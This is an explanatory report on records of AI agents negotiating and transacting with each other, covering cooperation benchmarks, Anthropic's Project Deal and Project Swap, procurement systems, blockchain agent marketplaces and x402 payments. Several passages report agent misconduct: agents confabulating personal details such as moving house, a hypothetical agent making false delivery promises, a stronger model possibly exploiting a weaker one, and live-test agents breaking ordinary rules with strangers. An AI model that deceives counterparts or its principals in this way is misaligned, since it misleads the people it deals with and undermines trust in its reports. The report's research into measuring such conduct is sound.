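# Records of AI agents dealing with one another in real use: where they exist and who can study them

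## What counts as a record of AI agents dealing with each other

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and can act along the way, for example by sending a message or making a payment. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a repeating cycle in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the agent's tools, and the result goes back to the model as new input.

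An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If a traveller sends an agent to find a cheap room and a hotel's sales agent answers, the traveller and the hotel are both principals. Dealings between agents that act for different principals are multi-principal interactions. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two users' assistants that try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date and bargain over it through a booking agent, until one gives way in return for a payment. Dealings within a team of agents that one owner runs are not multi-principal, because every agent serves the same interest.

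Deployment means use for a real purpose with real consequences, as opposed to simulation, testing or training. A log is a stored, time-stamped record of what an agent sent, received or did. A log that includes the content of messages is a transcript. Metadata are data about an exchange (who, when, how much) without its content. Logs exist only where a developer has added code to write them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes the logging of whole runs, of single calls to a model or tool, and of communication between agents or systems. A developer can log every call in detail without recording which messages came from somebody else's agent.

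### Why researchers want these records

Much of what researchers know about cooperation between AI models comes from cooperation tests, which are laboratory games or tasks that score how cooperatively a model behaves. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) derives such scores from five games. In the game of Chicken, a model's "risk appetite" is the share of rounds in which it does not swerve. In a Cournot duopoly, two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A model's cooperativeness is 1 if it produces the quantity that maximises the firms' joint profit, and 0 if it produces at least the Nash quantity, at which neither firm can gain by changing only its own output.

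Scoring a model's cooperation this way requires knowing the demand curve. Suppose two firms sell at a price equal to 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. Their joint profit peaks when each makes 30 units, and the Nash quantity is 40 units each. A model that produces 31 units is then close to full cooperation, which means a higher price for customers, and one that produces 39 is close to none. The experimenter can place the model on this scale because they wrote the demand curve, but a researcher studying a real market isn't given one.

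*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that, across 38 games, models from different providers (the companies that run the AI models behind agents) have become alike in competitive play but still differ in cooperation. If the same holds in real use, a buyer could swap one provider's agent for another's in an auction and notice little difference, but the swap would change how a negotiation or a joint venture turned out. The paper stresses the need to test whether the findings transfer to natural-language dealings with real economic stakes. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that scores from games predicted how well teams of agents did on scientific tasks. But those tasks also ran in a controlled setting, on synthetic data, so the result links one laboratory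 measure to another.

Reid and colleagues use the word validity for the degree to which an evaluation predicts behaviour in deployment. They consider validity especially hard to achieve when several organisations are involved, because a firm cannot inspect the other firms' agents. It therefore tests against simulated stand-ins, which may behave differently from the real agents, or arranges joint tests with the other firms. In open settings, even good historical data can become outdated as the environment changes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says "we know very little" about how agents behave in complex real-world settings with many agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and will presumably not all run on Claude.

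To test whether a cooperation score predicts how agents behave in real use, researchers therefore need records of that behavior from which they can calculate a comparable measure.

### Four layers, and the fields a study needs

A dealing between agents leaves a record with four layers. The first is the instructions and reasoning, which include what the principal told the agent, what other information the agent had, and any text the model wrote before it acted. The second is the messages and offers that pass between the agents. If the agents have different makers, an interoperability protocol (a shared set of rules for exchanging messages, tasks or payments) may set the format of these exchanges. The third is the agreement, the set of terms that both sides accepted. The fourth is the settlement record, the entry showing that a payment was made.

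To compare real conduct with a test score, a study needs these fields:

- the identity of both agents, and the model version behind each
- each principal's instructions, including price limits and permissions
- the options open to each agent when it acted
- the offers that either side refused, with their times
- the outcome
- whether each side kept the agreement

The list includes refused offers because a database of completed deals omits failed negotiations, and an agent that drives off half its counterparties may look excellent in its deals with the other half. It includes options because, as in the Cournot example, whether conduct is cooperative depends on what else the agent could have done. An agent's permissions are part of its options. Wang and colleagues treat permissions as a separate kind of log entry and note that an agent's identity alone does not reveal what it was allowed to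 do.

Advice on logging already covers much of this for a single agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers by default keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the system's other components, along with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and model identifiers. Such a log would work well for one side of a negotiation, but it would not contain the other principal's instructions, and it might end before anyone knew whether the goods had arrived. To match it with the other side's log, a researcher would also need an agent identifier, which is a label, often cryptographically signed, that links an action to a particular agent and perhaps to its model or owner.

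Laboratory experiments can already record nearly all the fields. *Agent Island* (2026), a benchmark built on games of alliance and elimination, includes 999 game logs involving 49 models. Each log has model identifiers, private messages, public pitches, the stated reasons for votes, and the winner. Only the models' reasoning is incomplete, because the logs include it only where the provider exposes it.

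### One purchase from first message to payment

In an invented example, a bakery wants a second-hand dough mixer. Its owner tells an AI purchasing agent to pay no more than $1,500 and to get the machine by the 20th of the month. A dealer has told its AI sales agent to list the mixer at $1,600 and to accept nothing below $1,250. The two businesses rent their agents from different application makers, which buy access to models from different providers. The agents deal with each other on an online marketplace, which passes payments to a payment service.

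The bakery's agent offers $1,200 for the mixer. The dealer's agent refuses and proposes $1,500 with a six-month warranty. The bakery's agent offers $1,350. The dealer's agent refuses again and proposes $1,400 with the warranty and delivery on the 18th, and the bakery's agent accepts. The marketplace writes an order with those terms. The payment service charges the bakery and credits the dealer, and the mixer arrives on the 21st, three days late.

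A researcher who has only the settlement record can see that $1,400 moved from one business to another on a certain day. The record doesn't show any haggling, and it may not show that agents were involved. The agreement adds the warranty and the promised delivery date, so a researcher who also had the delivery note could see that the dealer was three days late. The bargaining looks even in the messages, because the bakery's agent went up $200 from its opening offer and the dealer's agent came down $200 from the listed price.

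The instructions set the dealer's floor at $1,250 and the bakery's ceiling at $1,500, which left $250 to divide, of which the bakery kept $100 and the dealer $150. Had the bakery's ceiling been $1,410, the messages could have been the same word for word, but the bakery would have kept $10 out of $160. A transcript alone is therefore not enough to score how the agents shared the gains. It is also not enough to determine whether the dealer's agent made a false promise about delivery. The promise was false when the agent made it if the agent had a schedule showing no van free before the 21st, but not if the van broke down. Finding out which happened requires the instructions and reasoning layer on the dealer's side, which the bakery will never see.

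*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulates a labour market with none of these gaps. Its 25 agents post tasks, send sealed bids, choose a contractor, do the work and pay for it. The winning contractor is guaranteed half its bid, and the agent that posted the task decides on the rest after inspecting the result. The tasks come from benchmarks with known correct answers, which no one has in the mixer case, so the experimenters can calculate a false-dispute rate, the share of objectively good work for which the buyer paid less than 95% of the bid.

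### Who holds which layer

Six companies besides the bakery and the dealer took part in the purchase. The table lists the records each would ordinarily hold, given its role. What each actually holds depends on contracts, settings and how soon it deletes its data.

| Party | Instructions and reasoning | Messages and offers | Agreement | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery's model provider | Bakery's side, as far as it passed through the model | Those its model read or wrote | Only if the text reached the model | No |
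| Dealer's model provider | Dealer's side, as far as it passed through the model | Those its model read or wrote | Only if the text reached the model | No |
| Bakery's application maker | Bakery's side, with permissions and tool calls | Bakery's copy | Bakery's copy | A confirmation at most |
| Dealer's application maker | Dealer's side, with permissions and tool calls | Dealer's copy | Dealer's copy | A confirmation at most |
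| Marketplace | No | Yes, if the agents bargain on its system | Yes | Whether payment went through |
| Payment service | No | No | Amount and parties only | Yes |

No row in the table is complete, and the instructions and reasoning are always split between the two sides. Tomašev and colleagues point out more generally that when a system's agents answer to many different users and organisations, there may be no single party with access to the system's whole state. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that the deploying company's logs are better for understanding how a tool affects an agent's overall behaviour, while the tool maker's logs give more insight into the effects of the tool itself.

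If both agents ran on the same provider's model, that provider would hold both sets of instructions, but as the traffic of two unrelated customers. It would need a shared identifier to recognise them as one negotiation. A single firm holds all the layers together when it supplies both the agents and the market, as in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where agents traded the belongings of the company's staff.

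European law follows the same division. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires the provider of certain AI systems and the organisation that uses them to each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The "provider" is the firm that puts the system on the market, which for the bakery could be the application maker. The Act specifies no format for the log of an agent's session, so two companies could both comply and still have halves of the record that can't be combined.

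### Hard cases

Coding agents often split a job among subagents that they start themselves. *Transect* (2026) analyses one evaluation with 131 agent sessions and finds 922 records of access to shared files, 346 of which connect one subagent to another. These are literally records of agents dealing with each other, and they show that agents can do so through a file without exchanging a message. The purpose of 558 of the 922 remained unclear even to analysts who had the logs. All the subagents worked for one owner, so the records contain no interaction between agents with different owners and offer little evidence about bargaining between strangers.

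Agents within one organisation can still act for different principals. Reid and colleagues found that office agents acting for different people in the same organisation may encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. If two colleagues' scheduling agents compete for the same meeting room, they act for people who want different things, so their dealings count. Such cases are convenient for researchers because a single company may hold the logs of both sides.

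A script that always undercuts the cheapest rival by one cent is not an AI agent in the sense used here, because no model works out its next step. Running in a loop is not enough to make it one, since rule-based automation also does that, as Reid and colleagues observe. Records of such scripts can still be instructive. Tomašev and colleagues look to high-frequency trading, where much simpler algorithms react within fractions of a second, for hints about fast markets of AI agents, and pricing algorithms offer a similar comparison. When an AI agent bargains with a fixed script, the log is evidence of how one agent behaves, much as in a laboratory game against a preset strategy.

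Counts of interactions between agents could be too high or too low, because a record may not show whether a person or an agent was acting. A person can log in to an agent's account on a public site and write a post there. That post is not an agent's act, but readers see only the account name and the text, and would need the agent's own log to be sure that the model wrote the words. Reid and colleagues also warn that an undeclared agent can use a page meant for human customers, so a firm's customer-service log may contain dealings between two agents that the firm has filed as conversations with people.

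The last case is an agent being tested on the live internet. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), experimenters gave each of seven agents $300 and a computer and told it to make as much money as possible. The money was real, as were the strangers the agents dealt with, and some agents broke ordinary rules in those dealings. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents' logs, argues that benchmark logs do not reflect how people use agents, because the benchmark's creators chose the task and started the agent themselves. By that standard, the seven businesses are not deployment. It seems best to class them separately as live tests, which are good evidence of what an agent may do when dealing with real people but poor evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

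Records from the AI Village, which Kozobarich followed as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, belong in more than one category. The project's organisers gave several agents a shared goal, a computer each, a group chat and email. The group chat contains one team's internal messages. An email to someone outside the project belongs with the live tests, and if another principal's agent answered it, the exchange would also be multi-principal.

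### Simulated records are plentiful, deployment records are not

MIT Sloan describes a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times in simulation. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on another 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. Simulations involve no customers' private information and no trade secrets in the agents' instructions, and the experimenter can rerun them with one thing changed.

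Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) contains both kinds of record. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and agents traded the books for them. The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. They found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did, which one round of real trading could not have established. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, a problem that could only be found by involving real people with their own tastes. However, even the real trading was part of the company's own experiment, with its staff as the customers.

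There is much less for ordinary commerce. The large collections of real agent logs come mostly from programming. According to *AgentLogs*, Microsoft researchers characterised 13.5 million production conversations but published only aggregates, with no prompts, agent output or logs. SWE-chat includes the logs of nearly 18,000 conversations, and *AgentLogs* is many times larger. These open collections document developers working with their own agents and were not built to capture two agents bargaining for different principals.

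The scarcity of records has two possible explanations. The dealings themselves may still be rare. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and concluded that as of mid-2026 organisations had many agents but seldom connected them by design. Customer-facing agents mostly had narrow tasks and strict limits. Alternatively, dealings may be taking place, but companies keep the records or nobody recognises them as dealings between agents. Consumer agents, for example, had begun to turn up as "users" of customer-facing services. Because the consultation covered only a selection of firms, it can't show how many dealings are hidden in these ways. If rarity is the main cause, more records will become available over time, but if companies are keeping them, researchers will have to negotiate for access however common the dealings become.

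Funders of research on many-agent systems recognise the gap, though they approach it through laboratory research. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for proposals from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, says that most present-day cases involve teams run by a single principal and that more complex systems with many principals are beginning to emerge. It describes empirical work on the safety of multi-principal deployments as "bottlenecked by the need for realistic and reproducible testbeds" and says that stylised games have allowed progress but have important limitations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* contains the same passage word for word, so the two should count as one shared position rather than independent assessments.

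Both funders want to pay first for better simulation, with more agents, realistic tools, longer runs, and a principled account of the deployment conditions under which the results deserve trust. They treat deployment data as a means to that end, inviting methods for using the data to design test environments and to evaluate their external validity, meaning how far results hold outside the test. They also invite methods for logging information across many agents. Putting simulation first is understandable, since a research team can build a testbed without anyone's permission. But another simulation cannot check external validity, so the programme depends on someone obtaining at least some records from real use, with enough of the fields filled in to make the comparison.

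## Negotiation transcripts from agent marketplaces and procurement

When two agents bargain on a marketplace, every offer, refusal and acceptance passes through the operator's system, so the operator can log both sides of the negotiation. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, shows what else an operator could log. Each agent buys and sells at the same time. It searches listings, opens and pins some of them, messages sellers, makes offers and answers counter-offers. After a deal, it arranges a meeting or shipment and rates the other party. The operator of a real marketplace with these functions could see which alternatives an agent had looked at before it accepted a price. The ratings would also roughly indicate whether each side kept the agreement.

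An ordinary marketplace operator still doesn't have the instructions that principals gave their agents. Anthropic also had them in Project Deal and Project Swap, because it supplied both the agents and the market.

### Project Deal

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic ran a classified-ads market for staff at its San Francisco office. It gave each of 69 employees a $100 budget and afterwards paid them that amount as a gift card, plus what they had earned from sales and minus what they had spent. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers went into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work.

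The agents bargained in ordinary language on the company's Slack, without a fixed negotiation protocol. The system gave each agent a turn, in random order, to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. A long gap before a reply may therefore reflect the turn order rather than an agent's tactics. Nobody could intervene once trading had begun, and the agents did not go back to their principals for approval.

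Anthropic ran four independent copies of this market at the same time. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Run A was the real one, and participants carried out its deals in person. They learned which run was real only after a survey in which they judged the results of all four. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it.

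In the real run, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The goods included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. All four runs together produced 782 deals, with a total value of about $15,676 according to dgallitelli, a blogger who worked through the project's technical appendix. Goods changed hands only in the real run, so about three-quarters of the deals never led to an exchange.

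Because models were randomly assigned in Runs B and C, Anthropic could separate the effect of the model from that of the person. Some participants had Opus in one run and Haiku in the other, with the same belongings and instructions. In this comparison, Opus agents completed an average of 2.07 more deals than Haiku agents, a difference so large that chance alone would produce it only about one time in a thousand. Items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus agent, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

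The researchers compared prices in two ways. First, they looked at 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. A lab-grown ruby, for example, sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Second, they used the deals from all four runs to compare prices for the same item under different models. Opus sellers received $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is more than a tenth of the mean price of $20.05. Anthropic warns that the second method might overstate the effect, because agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

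The appendix also breaks down the two mixed runs by pairing, and dgallitelli reproduces the averages:

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Mean price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

When the seller used Opus, Haiku buyers paid $5.55 more on average than Opus buyers. The difference was 85 cents when the seller used Haiku. dgallitelli reads the $5.55 gap as the stronger model exploiting the weaker one. But that gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic estimated for the same item, and the averages in the table do not hold the item constant. Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive things from Opus sellers as well as paying more for them.

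The participants did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction with individual deals was slightly but not significantly higher for Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce. A company that only surveyed its customers would have missed a difference that is clear from the prices.

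The evidence on instructions is weaker, because participants chose their own. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and decide who had asked for aggressive bargaining. dgallitelli reports that about 41% had. Sellers with aggressive agents got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the remaining difference was about $1 and not significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents affects how well the agents perform.

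The evidence for the model's effects comes mainly from runs whose deals nobody carried out. This limits research on whether parties keep their agreements more than research on bargaining, because Runs B and C contain no deliveries that could have failed. Bargaining is less affected because the interviews were over before trading began and participants did not know which run would count, so they could not have prepared their agents more carefully for the real one.

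### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's own records of Project Deal contain nearly every field needed for a comparison with cooperation tests. The company knows which model each agent ran on, what its principal asked for, what else was for sale, which offers failed and what the final price was. Its researchers could also calculate how much of the gap between a seller's asking price and minimum price an agent had captured. In the mixer example, the equivalent calculation was impossible without the dealer's private instructions.

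Outsiders have much less to work with. Anthropic published a write-up that quotes a few short exchanges, and an appendix covering the data, the estimation method and the full regression results. According to dgallitelli, Anthropic did not release the dataset or register its analysis plan in advance. Outsiders can therefore check whether the reported estimates are plausible and consistent with each other, but they cannot score the negotiations differently or look for conduct that Anthropic did not measure.

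The blog post states that the agents never identified themselves as AI in any negotiation, but one of the exchanges that Anthropic quotes contradicts this. The buyer's agent explains that its human has allowed it to buy a gift for itself, and gives its name as Claude. The seller's agent answers that the ping-pong balls are going to "a fellow Claude". With the full transcripts, anyone could count how often agents disclosed what they were.

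The interviews would be just as useful as the transcripts. In another negotiation, over a day out with an employee's dog, an agent apologised for its late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic describes the details as confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online. A reader with only the transcript might have thought the principal had really moved house. To measure honesty, a researcher would have to compare the agents' statements with what their principals had told them.

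### Project Swap

Anthropic published the results of Project Swap, its staff book exchange, on September 24, 2026, and calls it a more controlled sequel. Each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes. An agent then pitched the participant's book on an open trading floor and haggled with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to get a book they would enjoy. Because the agents traded books for books, the quality of a deal depended on the participants' tastes rather than price.

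The researchers therefore needed a measure of those tastes that did not come from the agents. They asked each participant to rank ten books and compared that ranking with the agent's ranking of the same books. Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agent put the two books in the same order as its principal in 61% of them. Random ordering would match about half the pairs, so the chat improved on guessing by only about five pairs in 45, though Anthropic considers 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

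This helps explain why the company blamed the market's shortcomings mainly on what the agents did not know. In an extreme case from the earlier Project Deal, an agent bought its principal the same snowboard the person already owned. Finding that mistake requires comparing the deal with the principal's possessions. In the transcript alone, the purchase might look like a success, because the agent found something its principal would like and negotiated a price. Project Swap's rankings allowed a similar comparison for every participant.

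In the reruns, the model again mattered more than the instructions. This supports the weaker evidence from Project Deal, because this time the researchers changed the instructions themselves. However, the reruns are simulations that start from real people's preferences, and no books changed hands as a result. Outsiders could not produce such reruns from transcripts alone, because they would also need to know the agents' starting instructions and what each agent knew about its principal.

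Anthropic published a write-up of the results on the web and as a PDF. To check the 61% figure independently, a researcher would need the agents' rankings and the participants' own rankings. To test whether the agents bargained well with the information they had, they would also need the chats and the trading messages. Sharing these records would expose fewer commercial secrets than sharing the logs of a real supplier negotiation, though even a short chat about books can be personal. The appendix to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a precedent for outside access, a pilot with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR.

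### Employees, one provider and small sums

The participants in both experiments worked for the same company, and in Project Deal they were volunteers. One told Claude that because the market would be with coworkers, it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Coworkers will see each other again, so they have reasons to be generous that strangers lack. If a cooperation score matched conduct in this market, the match might be partly due to the workplace setting.

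All the agents were also versions of Claude, so the experiments can show what happens when a strong model meets a weaker one from the same provider, but not how Claude bargains with a competitor's model. This is a serious limitation for research on cooperation, since laboratory games suggest that cooperation is where providers' models still differ. dgallitelli compares Project Deal with 51,906 laboratory trials in which Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of 25 models, at 71.5%. But the agents in Project Deal ran on Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so that score cannot be compared directly with their conduct.

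The sums were small too. Half the items sold for $12 or less, and participants were trading things they had decided they could do without. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and that agents may face very different incentives when they deal with corporations. As dgallitelli notes, a week may also be too short for reputations to form. An agent that will deal with the same supplier every month has more reason to keep its promises than one selling a single bicycle.

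Even a reliable result about haggling would apply to only part of commerce. Practical Ecommerce points out that most online purchases are at fixed prices, so a seller might gain little from an agent that bargains better. Such results are more relevant to second-hand goods and supplier contracts, where the parties negotiate.

The finding that stronger models get better deals has some support from outside Anthropic, which considers it similar to the conclusions of Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) on model size and negotiating ability. This is a rare case in which researchers can compare a laboratory result with one from a market with real belongings and find the two consistent. But the comparison concerns bargaining strength, and researchers cannot tell from the price alone whether an agent did well for its principal by finding terms that suited both sides or by taking more of a fixed gain.

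### Procurement software

Companies already use AI to negotiate purchases from suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, whose systems handle more supplier deals than human teams could manage and produce binding contracts. These are real deployments with higher stakes than an office book swap, and the companies have a continuing interest in the outcome.

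Often, though, only the buyer has an agent. In Walmart's system, as Van Hoek and colleagues described it in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022, the suppliers' staff typed the replies to the chatbot. A log of such a negotiation is good evidence of how software treats a human counterpart, but it is not a record of two agents dealing with each other. The same is true of Project Vend, an earlier Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran vending machines for human customers.

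The distinction is easy to miss when articles discuss different kinds of negotiation together. PYMNTS presents the three companies alongside the MIT negotiation competition, where agents negotiated with each other but there were no goods or binding contracts. The companies' contracts are binding, but the other party may be a person. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) also lists Walmart's system with Project Deal and Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace. In Magentic Marketplace, both the customers and the businesses are agents, but the whole market is simulated.

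As with undeclared agents in customer service, a procurement log may not show when a supplier starts to use an agent too. A person is still negotiating for the supplier while a sales manager reads and edits an AI assistant's drafts, but if the supplier later connects the assistant directly to the buyer's system, the negotiation is between two agents. To count negotiations between agents, a researcher would have to ask the suppliers as well as the buyer.

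The buyer needs to keep the final terms, because they form part of a contract, and the software needs the limits within which it may bargain. If the buyer also keeps the messages, it has a complete account of its own side. The other side's limit is still missing, as in the mixer example, so a researcher could measure how much of its permitted range the buyer's agent used, but not how the two sides divided the gain.

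Outside analysis of these systems has relied on the companies' cooperation. The *Harvard Business Review* article on Walmart, co-written by company managers, reported overall results, such as the share of suppliers that reached a deal, rather than individual transcripts. Another business can use such figures to judge whether the software is worth buying, but not whether its agent kept promises, concealed relevant facts or passed up terms that would have suited both sides better.

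### Agents that hire other agents

A few marketplaces let one agent hire another for a task, such as producing a forecast. Catalogues where a person buys an agent for a business's staff to use are more common. Some of the agent-to-agent marketplaces record jobs on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read and no single participant can quietly alter.

Virtuals Protocol, a cryptocurrency project, introduced one such system, the Agent Commerce Protocol, in 2025. A client agent requests a job and agrees on terms with a contractor. A program on the ledger holds the payment while the contractor works, and an evaluator may judge the result before the program releases the money. The design resembles the simulated labour market in *Diagon*, but the payments are real.

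Olas, another blockchain project, runs a marketplace on which agents pay other agents to answer requests. The ledger holds a short digital fingerprint of each request and each answer, and the full text is in a public file-storage network. Where the files remain available, a researcher can read what the client asked for and what it received without a company's permission, whereas Project Deal gives outsiders no comparable access.

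The public record is incomplete. The ledger identifies the parties by account address, and one owner may control both the client and the contractor. A simple script can also place an order, so an entry does not prove that an AI model decided to place it. The ledger omits the principals' instructions, the agents' reasoning, and any offers the agents discussed elsewhere and rejected. Many jobs also have a listed price, which leaves little to negotiate.

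Outsiders can use an open ledger to count jobs, trace payments and see how often evaluators reject work. They can also test whether a contractor that once delivered poor work finds fewer clients later, which a one-week experiment cannot show. But a low rejection rate could mean that contractors are reliable, that clients seldom check, or that the same person owns both agents. Randomly assigning agents would help separate these explanations, but nobody does this on an open ledger.

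### Experiment or deployment

Company-run markets have a large advantage over ordinary commercial logs because the experimenter decides who gets which model. If sellers with an expensive agent received 15% more for their goods in an ordinary marketplace, the reason might be that they also had better goods or were willing to wait longer for a buyer. Project Deal largely avoids this problem because participants in its mixed runs were randomly assigned Opus or Haiku.

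Experimenters can also change the rules of the market. *Who Should Know What?* treats the effect of information on agents' conduct as a question for experiments. In one arrangement it considers, a mediator receives exact information from both sides and uses it to draw up an agreement, without revealing the private details to the negotiating agents. An experimenter can run several such arrangements in parallel and compare the results, which a commercial operator would rarely do with the same customers.

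The objection is that these markets exist only because researchers created them. Anthropic recruited the participants and supplied the agents, and in Project Deal it also handed out the money. It says that letting agents close deals without any human approval is not how it thinks people should deploy them. In August 2026 Anthropic described true multiagent systems as "still in their infancy". It found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. Agents in commerce will often be peers of this kind, and a short experiment gives them little time to act as long-lived peers would.

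The objection is correct about frequency, because nobody can use Project Deal to estimate how often agents mislead each other in ordinary trade or what share of real negotiations end without a deal. It is weaker against the comparison between models, because the agents were serving real people's wishes and the assignment was random. Such a market may be most useful as an intermediate test. Researchers could give the same model versions a set of cooperation tests, use the scores to predict which agents would share gains and keep promises, and then compare the predictions with the transcripts.

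If the scores did not predict conduct among friendly colleagues, with known models and simple goods, there would be little reason to trust them when companies bargain against each other. A successful prediction would be less informative, because researchers would still need commercial records to learn whether the scores also predict conduct when the sums are larger and the counterparts unfamiliar.

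Anthropic may eventually hold such records itself. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that the company is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it sends its own agents into such negotiations.

Outside researchers could produce transcripts they can share without waiting for that. The participants' budgets in Project Deal totaled $6,900, not counting the cost of running the models or the staff's time. A university could afford to run a market of that size. It could use models from several providers and ask participants at the start for permission to publish the negotiations.

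## Payment records and what they prove

Transcripts of commercial bargaining between agents are scarce, but anyone can look up well over a hundred million payments made through x402, a protocol designed for AI agents. It lets software pay for something on the web without an account, a card or a person at a checkout. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, developed it, and Visa reports that the Linux Foundation now looks after it. The name comes from the web status code 402 "Payment Required", which engineers set aside in 1997 for a kind of online payment that never became routine.

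x402 payments mostly settle on public blockchains in USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar. The records are open, but it is hard to tell from them whether a payment had two separate parties, or whether either party was an AI agent.

### From request to settlement

Suppose an agent wants market data that a web service sells for one cent per request. Coinbase's *How x402 works* and the *x402 Specification v2* describe the exchange:

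1. The agent requests the data.
2. The service replies that it requires payment. It states the price, the address to pay and the currencies it accepts, and it may describe the data.
3. The agent signs a payment authorisation and sends the request again with the authorisation attached. The authorisation contains the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the period in which it is valid (65 seconds in the specification's example) and a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice.
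4. The service passes the authorisation to a facilitator, usually an outside company, which checks the signature and the payer's balance.
5. The service prepares the data and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, which moves the cent, and pays the network fee.
6. The service sends the data with a confirmation of the payment.

Only the settlement in the fifth step becomes public. Anyone can read the amount, the time, and the addresses of the payer, the recipient and the party that submitted the payment. An address is a long string of characters with no name attached.

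The price quote and the description of the data remain in the private messages. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that each payment request carries a web address, a description and a reason, and that the protocol passes these unfiltered to the service and then to the facilitator. A facilitator may therefore know what an agent bought and why, while the public can see only that one address sent another a cent.

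Some x402 payments leave even less of a record, because sellers can delay settlement and collect for many purchases at once. Circle offers a service that gathers signed authorisations and settles only the net positions on the blockchain, so a thousand one-cent purchases need not appear as a thousand entries. If more sellers do this, the public record will become less detailed even as agents buy more.

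### Card and checkout records stay with the companies

Cards don't suit purchases this small. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard online card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent request would be thirty times the price. Visa distinguishes small payments between pieces of software from purchases an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, which look like ordinary online shopping and work well with cards.

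When an agent pays by card, the shop, the payment processor, the card network and the bank each keep a record, and none of them publishes it. Most checkout systems for agents don't publish their records either. *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), by Noah Hodge of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, compares four payment standards: Google's AP2, which verifies that a user authorised the purchase; ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, for buying within a conversation with an assistant; MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, for payments between machines; and x402. Only x402's full volume is directly visible on public ledgers.

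The private records would often be more useful for studying cooperation. A card customer who never receives the goods can dispute the charge, which leaves a file with a complaint, a reply and a decision. Disputes over agents' purchases may be harder to interpret because, as Visa notes, the rules assume that purchases happen at human speed and usually involve one clear order. Still, the best payment record of a purchase like the bakery's $1,400 mixer would probably be held by a card company or a bank, since the public ledgers mainly cover purchases worth cents.

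### 136.7 million payments on Base

The most thorough study of x402 is *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which covers Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. It counted 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.1 million from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026.

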